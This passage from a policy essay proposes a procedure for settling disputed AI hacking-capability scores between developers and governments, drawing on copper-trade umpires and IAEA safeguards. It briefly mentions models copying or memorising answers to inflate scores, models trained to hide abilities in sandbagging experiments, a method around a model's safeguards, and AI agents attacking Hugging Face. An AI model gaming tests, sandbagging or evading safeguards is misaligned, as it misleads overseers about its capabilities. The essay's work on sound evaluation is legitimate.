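If a government could keep testing until it got the result it wanted, it would eventually find almost any model near the threshold dangerous. The law could prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and raising the bar slightly. With three tests and a bar of 52%, the chance of a false finding for this model is about 8%, slightly lower than with one test and a bar of 50%. The government's 56% would still be above the 52% bar.

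Even a valid high score proves only that the model solved those tasks. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to make sure that we can learn much from results about settings that weren't tested. A model that breaks into practice computers may fail against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

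### Four ways to decide the case

| Rule | Result in the invented case | How it can miss a real hazard | How it can report a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first two | 49%, not crossed | A weak test pulls down a good one | An inflated score pulls up a fair one |
| Middle of three | 49%, not crossed | Two weak tests outweigh a good one | Two inflated scores outweigh a fair one |
| Highest score that survives a check of the transcripts | 56%, crossed, if the score survives | Every test is weak, or the checkers reject valid solutions | Chance, or leaks and cheating that the checkers miss |
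| Joint estimate with its uncertainty | About a 48% chance that the model crossed | The estimate allows too little for weak testing | The estimate allows too little for inflated scores |

With a threshold, the middle-result rule amounts to a majority vote, because the middle of three scores reaches 50% only if at least two of them do. This protects well against chance. For the model that can really solve 45% of the tasks, the middle score reaches 50% about 2% of the time, compared with 24% for the highest score.

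A majority vote protects poorly against weak elicitation. Suppose a model can solve 56% of the tasks with good tools, but each of three evaluators has only a 40% chance of setting them up. If we ignore chance error, at least two evaluators will succeed 35% of the time, and at least one 78% of the time. Taking the middle result would miss this hazard in about two cases out of three.

Taking the highest score makes sense only if somebody checks how the model got it. In the invented case, the government's model solved 112 tasks and needed 100, so the checkers could reject 12 solutions without changing the finding. If they rejected 13, the score would fall to 49.5%, below the threshold. They would probably notice if the model had copied an answer file, but a remembered answer is much harder to spot because it can look like a quick and competent solution.

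The checkers should also read the failures, since technical faults can cause some of them. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures. At that rate, 46 of the developer's 116 failures would show signs of faults, and the model would have needed to solve only 16 of those 46 tasks to reach the threshold.

### Estimating the chance that the model crossed

A joint estimate tries to explain both scores instead of choosing between them. In a simple version, there are two possible explanations for the 14-point gap. Either the developer's tools were weak and the government's score is fair, or something inflated the government's score and the developer's is fair. If the government's 56% is fair, with a standard error of 3.5 points, the chance that the model can really solve at least 50% is about 96%. If the developer's 42% is fair, the chance is about 1%. So:

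chance of crossing = 0.96w + 0.01(1 − w)

Here w is the probability that the developer's tools were weak. If both explanations are equally likely, the result is about 48%. If the transcripts make weak tools three times as likely as an inflated score, the result rises to 72%. The umpire's transcripts could be more useful than its 49% score, which does little to distinguish between the explanations because the umpire might have used mediocre tools or some of the leaked tasks.

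CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability. Evaluators could extend it by adding a term for each evaluator's harness. But two scores for one model would show only which harness produced the higher score, not which score was right.

The weakness of a joint estimate is that somebody has to choose w, and the developer and the government will probably choose differently. But they would then be arguing about why their scores differ, and evidence can settle part of that argument.

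They also need to decide how sure they want to be. The fuel trade already does this when a specification is critical, by holding the average to a stricter limit than the one in the contract. Suppose the government accepts only a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. If chance is the only source of error, the average of two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest average that clears a model is:

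50 − 1.645 × 2.5 ≈ 45.9%

An average of 49% would not be low enough. (Under the fuel procedure, two scores that differed by 14 points would be too far apart to average.) With the joint estimate, a similar standard would impose the duty unless the chance of crossing was below 5%, so the developer would have to show that w was no more than about 4%. Such a demanding standard may be right for a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid, but it may be hard to justify if the duty is expensive and the hazard modest.

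### What the two sides want to find

A copper seller always wants a higher grade and the buyer a lower one, but the result an AI developer wants depends on the test. High programming scores attract customers and investors. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. By then, the company's market value had risen about tenfold since it went public, to $65 billion, and it planned to raise more money in Shanghai.

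High hacking scores can bring both publicity and restrictions. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had offered the public before, and critics wondered whether this was genuine concern or "aggressive marketing", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut*.

Days after the launch, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

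Amazon researchers had reported the method, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a neutral laboratory could check part of the claim by giving other models the same tasks. The dispute was about safeguards rather than a capability score, but it shows how much a single finding of hazard can harm a developer.

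Governments also have mixed motives. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates" when CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. A government that wants its own companies to succeed may also prefer not to find hazards in their models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, and that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. These reports don't show that anyone altered a score.

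The NSA decides which models are covered, and it also uses them. DiMolfetta reported in June that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Two months later, a senior official wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Because developers may give the government early access to covered models, the agency could gain from a low threshold. It could also be reluctant to report a hazard if doing so might lead to losing a useful tool.

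CAISI's testers have little power to resist such pressures. Their results seem to have had little influence on the decision to block Fable and Mythos, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader at the time, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

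A mine and a smelter can discover a bias by comparing their results over many lots. Outsiders cannot do this for the American tests because the testing framework is confidential and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to hand over key documents about the framework. A foreign institute could provide a second opinion, but the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

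The traders' procedure is weakest when both sides want the same answer. Suppose a model can solve 53% of the tasks, but the developer wants to avoid the duty and the government wants a quick release. Neither puts much effort into elicitation, and they report 47% and 48%. Because the gap is only one point, they settle on 47.5% without sending the model to an umpire.

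## A procedure for settling contested capability measurements

In nuclear safeguards, governments already compare their own measurements with a plant operator's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Operators declare how much material they hold, and inspectors measure some of it again with their own instruments or send samples to the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

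### How nuclear inspectors compare results

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve with each method and material. The agency bases most of these figures on a database of more than 30 years of paired results from operators and inspectors. Experts from plants, laboratories and inspectorates then review the figures, which are goals, not legal requirements. They vary widely with the material. Sampling adds a random error of about 0.05% for uranium oxide pellets but 10% for dirty scrap. The agency used to revise the tables about once a decade. Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues report in *International Target Values* (2024) that it now reviews them continuously.

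Suppose an operator declares that a can of plutonium oxide contains 2,000 grams of plutonium, based on titration, and an inspector checks the can with a neutron counter. The target errors are 0.21% for the titration and 1.1% for the counter. Burr et al. (2016) describe the usual test, which raises an alarm if the results differ by more than about three standard deviations:

alarm limit = 3 × √(0.21² + 1.1²) ≈ 3.4%

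That is about 67 grams. This test would usually miss a 2% shortfall in one can, so inspectors also look at the average difference over many cans. Each target has a random and a systematic part, and only the random part shrinks as inspectors measure more cans. The alarm limit on the average is about 1.7% for twenty cans, and measuring thousands would reduce it only to 1.6%.

Inspectors investigate the cause of an alarm, as *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains. They have good reason not to split the difference the way copper traders do. If the operator declared 2,000 grams of plutonium and the inspector found 1,800, settling on 1,900 would write off half of the missing material. An alarm does not prove theft. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older report, notes that discrepancies normally have innocent causes and that the follow-up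 is meant to find out whether a particular one matters. The 2022 edition of the target values has a place for an appendix on evaluating the results, but the agency had not yet written it.

A procedure for AI models could borrow the target values and the investigation from the inspectors, and the simultaneous exchange and the umpire from the traders. The steps below combine those practices and have not been tested as a whole. They use the hypothetical law from the previous section, with its threshold of 50% of a large pool of hacking tasks.

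### Before anyone tests the model

The developer and the government first write down what they are measuring. This might be the share of tasks in the pool that the model solves in one attempt, with its safeguards off and at most 5 million tokens per task, counting a copied answer as a failure. Without the rule on copied answers, their results could differ as much as METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides also agree before the test on how to turn the scores into a finding, because afterward each will know which rule helps it. Even a precise definition may describe the wrong thing, such as success against practice computers that nobody is guarding.

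The developer then freezes a snapshot of the model and computes a hash of its files, settings and safeguards. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters any of these, so the umpire can later check that it has the same version. But when the government tests the model over the internet, it cannot use the hash to confirm which model is answering. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the European Commission's own tests of AI models, deals with this by allowing the Commission to request the model's weights and access to the computers that host it. The developer may also be selling a newer version by the time the dispute ends, so the agreement should require a quick retest after any substantial change.

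Next, an independent party draws 400 tasks at random from the pool and divides them at random into two sets of 200. Both sides use one set, and the other stays sealed for the umpire. The developer gets the shared tasks only after freezing the snapshot, so it cannot train the model on them.

Either side could still adjust its tools to suit the shared tasks, but the sealed set provides a check. If a model scores 56% on the shared tasks and 44% on the sealed ones with the same tools, the 12-point drop is suspicious, because chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. A 6-point drop would prove little. Good tasks are expensive to write, and the two sides would have to retire the shared set after each test so that later models could not learn from it. A developer that hosts the model could also copy the sealed tasks from its logs, but the Commission can require it to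 switch off such logging during a test.

Using the same tasks narrows the gap that chance can cause, from about 10 points to 4.4 in the earlier example. But the average of the two scores says less about the whole pool, because both contain the same task-selection error, just as two copper assays contain the same sampling error:

standard error of the average = √(3.16² + 1.58²/2) ≈ 3.4 points

Here 3.16 is the error from choosing the tasks and 1.58 is the error from randomness in the model's answers. With separately chosen tasks, the standard error was 2.5 points. If the government accepts only a 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold, the highest average score at which it can clear a model falls from 45.9% to about 44.5%. Using more tasks would help, but repeating the same ones would help little.

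Finally, the two sides must agree on the harness and budget. They should use the same tools to check whether either made a mistake, but the best tools they can build to find out how dangerous a model is. No single harness serves both purposes, so the procedure needs two runs. In the common run, both sides use the same harness and budget. In the open run, each uses its own tools, within an agreed limit on computing and staff time. The splitting limit applies only to the common run, because a gap in the open run may simply mean that one side built better tools.

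A developer could undermine the open run more easily than any other step, because it knows its model best and nobody can easily tell a lack of effort from a lack of ability. The run also has an agreed budget, which an attacker would not have.

### Exchanging the scores

A hash can do the job of the withheld passwords in Solaris's copper contract. Each side computes a hash of a file that contains its score and a long random number, and sends only the hash. When both hashes have arrived, the two sides disclose their files. The random number is necessary because a test with 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores, so the other side could otherwise hash each one and find the match. Each side should also send a hash of its transcripts, so that nobody can edit them later without being detected.

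This prevents a side from changing its score after seeing the other's, but a side could still run the test several times beforehand and choose which score to submit. A developer that secretly ran the common test ten times and reported the lowest score would lower its result by about 2.4 points on average. The two sides could prevent this by running the test on computers that a third party controls and that record every attempt.

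The splitting limit for the common run should come from earlier joint tests, as the nuclear target values do. The 4.4 points cover only randomness in the model's answers. Evaluators may also differ in lasting ways, for instance because their computers are set up differently. If joint tests put the standard deviation of those differences at 1.5 points, then:

splitting limit = 1.96 × √(2 × 1.5² + 2 × 1.58²) ≈ 6 points

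The 1.5 is invented, and nobody can replace it with a reliable figure yet. The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B by the American, British and Singaporean institutes produced only three results for each benchmark. Burr et al. simulated how many paired measurements nuclear inspectors need to estimate their errors. Four pairs from two inspection periods left too much uncertainty, while 30 to 50 pairs from three to five periods were usually feasible. For AI evaluators, the equivalent of several inspection periods would be joint tests of several models, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next.

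### When the scores are too far apart

Suppose the model solves 84 of the 200 shared tasks in the developer's common run (42%) and 102 in the government's (51%). The 9-point gap exceeds the limit. The model solved 26 tasks only in the government's run and 8 only in the developer's. Before they pay an umpire, the two sides compare transcripts, and they start with the pairs from these 34 tasks.

They find that the developer's test computer could not download a file needed for 12 of the tasks. When the developer fixes this and reruns those tasks, the model solves 9 more. In the government's run, the model copied the answer to 4 tasks. The difference between the corrected scores, 93 tasks (46.5%) and 98 (49%), is within the limit. Averaging the original scores would have kept half of each error.

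The readers should also check a random selection of the other tasks, since a fault that affects both runs leaves no difference between their results. They should not know which side produced which transcript, or each side's experts will look hardest for the mistakes that help their employer. Transcripts can contain trade secrets and working methods of attack, so only a few people can read them. The Commission's regulation offers a useful model. In cases that may end in a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents from the Commission's file, under terms that forbid them to pass the contents on, even to the developer.

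In the common run, the model now appears to be just below the threshold, but too close to it to be cleared. In the open run, however, the model solves 48% of the tasks with the developer's tools and 56% with the government's. If the two sides agreed beforehand to use the highest score that is upheld after a check of the transcripts, the model has crossed the threshold unless the developer can show that the 56% is wrong.

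The case then goes to an umpire, whose main job is to find out whether the high score is real. The umpire runs both sides' tools on the 200 sealed tasks without knowing whose tools they are. If the government's tools again produce a score of about 54%, the finding stands, because nobody could have adapted the tools to those tasks. A score of 44% would suggest that the government had fitted its tools to the shared tasks. The weak point is the umpire's skill, since it has to operate two unfamiliar sets of tools well.

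The procedure should send some cases to an umpire even when the two sides' results are close, because if both want a low score, they may agree on one that is wrong. It should refer every case just below the threshold, and some of the others at random. If a government tests twelve models a year and refers one agreed case in ten, there is a 72% chance that the umpire sees at least one. Any particular weak test still has a 90% chance of escaping review, which is why random selection is not enough for cases near the threshold.

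### What becomes final, and what happens meanwhile

A copper settlement can be final because the smelter soon melts the cargo, but a model may stay in use for years while people find better ways to use it. So a finding should be final only for the model snapshot, tasks and tools the umpire tested. Either side could ask for a new test if it had evidence of fraud, an obvious error or a better way to bring out the model's ability. Some grain contracts make a government certificate final even if it is wrong, which would be dangerous here. But a right to reopen a case also lets the loser keep arguing. Limiting new tests to one every six months would help, with an exception for evidence of a serious new hazard.

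During a copper dispute, the mine already has 90% of the estimated payment, and the companies can correct any error later with money. But the developer of an open-weight model should wait for the finding before release, because nobody can undo the release once people have downloaded copies. The developer of a closed model could meanwhile offer it to a limited group of customers, with the safeguards that the law would require above the threshold.

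A government could use these precautions to delay a product just by disputing a score, so both sides need deadlines. If the developer is late, it could be required to accept the government's score, just as a late company must accept the other side's result under Solaris's contract. If the government is late, the precautions could end, but a dangerous model might then go on sale because an official missed a date. The umpire should be able to grant one short extension.

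The trade's rule that the loser pays the umpire works even less well for AI capability measurements than for copper. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits. If a delayed release costs a developer $10 million a week, the developer loses $400,000 in about seven hours. A fee of that size would not discourage it from making a weak objection, but could stop a small company from making a good one. It would be better for developers and governments to pay into a fund in advance, so that the umpire's income does not depend on who wins.

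After the dispute, the umpire should publish the scores, the methods, the splitting limit and the reasons for its finding, but not the tasks or any working attack. Outsiders could then check over several years whether one side's scores are always higher. They would need many cases, though, and a government may test only a few models near a threshold each year.

### Who could be the umpire?

| Candidate | Skill | Access and secrecy | Funding and independence |
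|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator, such as METR | Experience with the newest models | Needs the developer's cooperation and may have to accept limits on what it publishes | May depend on developers for models and computing |
| Another country's institute, such as UK AISI | Experience with hacking tests | May not be allowed to see secret tasks | Public money, but its government may have interests of its own |
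| Accredited laboratory | Careful records, but no proof that it can bring out a model's full ability | Could work on the developer's own servers | Can charge ordinary fees, but may hope for more work from the developer |
| Expert from the EU's scientific panel | Depends on the expert | The Commission can request access | Independent of developers, but works for the Commission |

OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 in credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An umpire that relies on one party's product may share its blind spots, like a laboratory that uses the same method as the buyer, though neither the credits nor the choice of model shows that METR's conclusions were wrong. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, a condition that would be unacceptable in an umpire's contract.

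A foreign institute avoids most of these ties, but it can work only if both governments allow it, and the White House's reported request about UK AISI suggests that they may not. When the tasks are classified, as in the NSA's test, even a close ally may not be able to see them. The umpire would then have to be a domestic team with security clearance, from outside the agency that ran the first test.

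Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 would not prove an AI evaluator's skill, just as it does not prove an assay laboratory's. To test their skill, evaluators would need something like the metal trade's reference powders. An organiser could give them models whose abilities it already knows, including some trained to hide those abilities, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging experiments. An evaluator that missed most of the hidden abilities should not be an umpire, even if it is accredited.

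Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, and the European Commission pays them for work that its AI Office requests. But if the Commission is a party to the dispute, an expert it selects and pays resembles the buyer's laboratory more than an umpire, so the developer would need a say in choosing the expert.

A private evaluator paid from a common fund looks like the most practical choice today for a closed model and unclassified tasks. The two sides should agree on a short list of evaluators before any dispute and use them in turn. If they cannot agree, a neutral body should appoint one, as Gafta does in the grain trade. But there are so few capable evaluators that each may have recently worked for one of the parties.

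### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can test a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office may also first discuss the developer's own tests with the developer. This could clear up misunderstandings early, but it lets the Office see the developer's results before producing its own, which a simultaneous exchange is meant to prevent.

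The implementing regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation gives developers two opportunities to object. When the Commission appoints an expert, the developer can submit reasons to doubt that person's independence or qualifications. The Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than Thompson Creek's copper contract, which excludes only laboratories working for one of the companies at the time.

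The second opportunity comes if the Commission plans to fine the developer. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, normally not counting supporting evidence, so the developer could attach its transcripts and an independent laboratory's results. The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings, and the file does not include the Commission's internal documents.

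The developer can therefore contest a measurement, but it has to take the challenge to the body that made or commissioned it. The Court of Justice can then review a fine. The regulation has no splitting limit and does not provide for a retest or a third measurement. It does not appear to prevent the Commission from agreeing to one, and an umpire's report could be useful evidence for either side.

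The Commission can act much faster if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures based on a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the law, and can keep a model off the market. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft gave developers no right to be heard before such an order, and that the power went beyond the AI Act. The final article keeps the power and still provides no such right. An urgent danger can justify acting first, but the developer should get a hearing and a retest soon afterwards. The regulation sets no date for either.

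### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. The auditor would therefore check the company's procedures more than remeasure its model. A disputed capability score would matter mainly as part of the developer's own risk assessment.

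The law does contain several rules that would suit an umpire. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must also publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

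The auditor's qualifications were controversial. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who said nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the work, but the industry group TechNet still objected to leaving such judgements to private companies. An umpire would face the same objection, and its best answer would be a published record of how well it had measured models of known ability.

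California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, comes closer to creating a group of possible umpires. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set the requirements for designating "independent verification organizations", which need expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows them to charge a market rate to the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, careless records or misleading reports.

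No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the law has no procedure for contesting their results or getting a second test. A developer that disagrees could hire another organisation, but nobody would have to decide between the two reports. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can hear evidence that the audit was wrong. Grain contracts that make the inspection certificate final mostly rule out such evidence.

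Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A government and a developer could choose an umpire from the registry, so it could do part of what Gafta's register of laboratories does for grain traders. They would still have to write the rest of the procedure into a contract.
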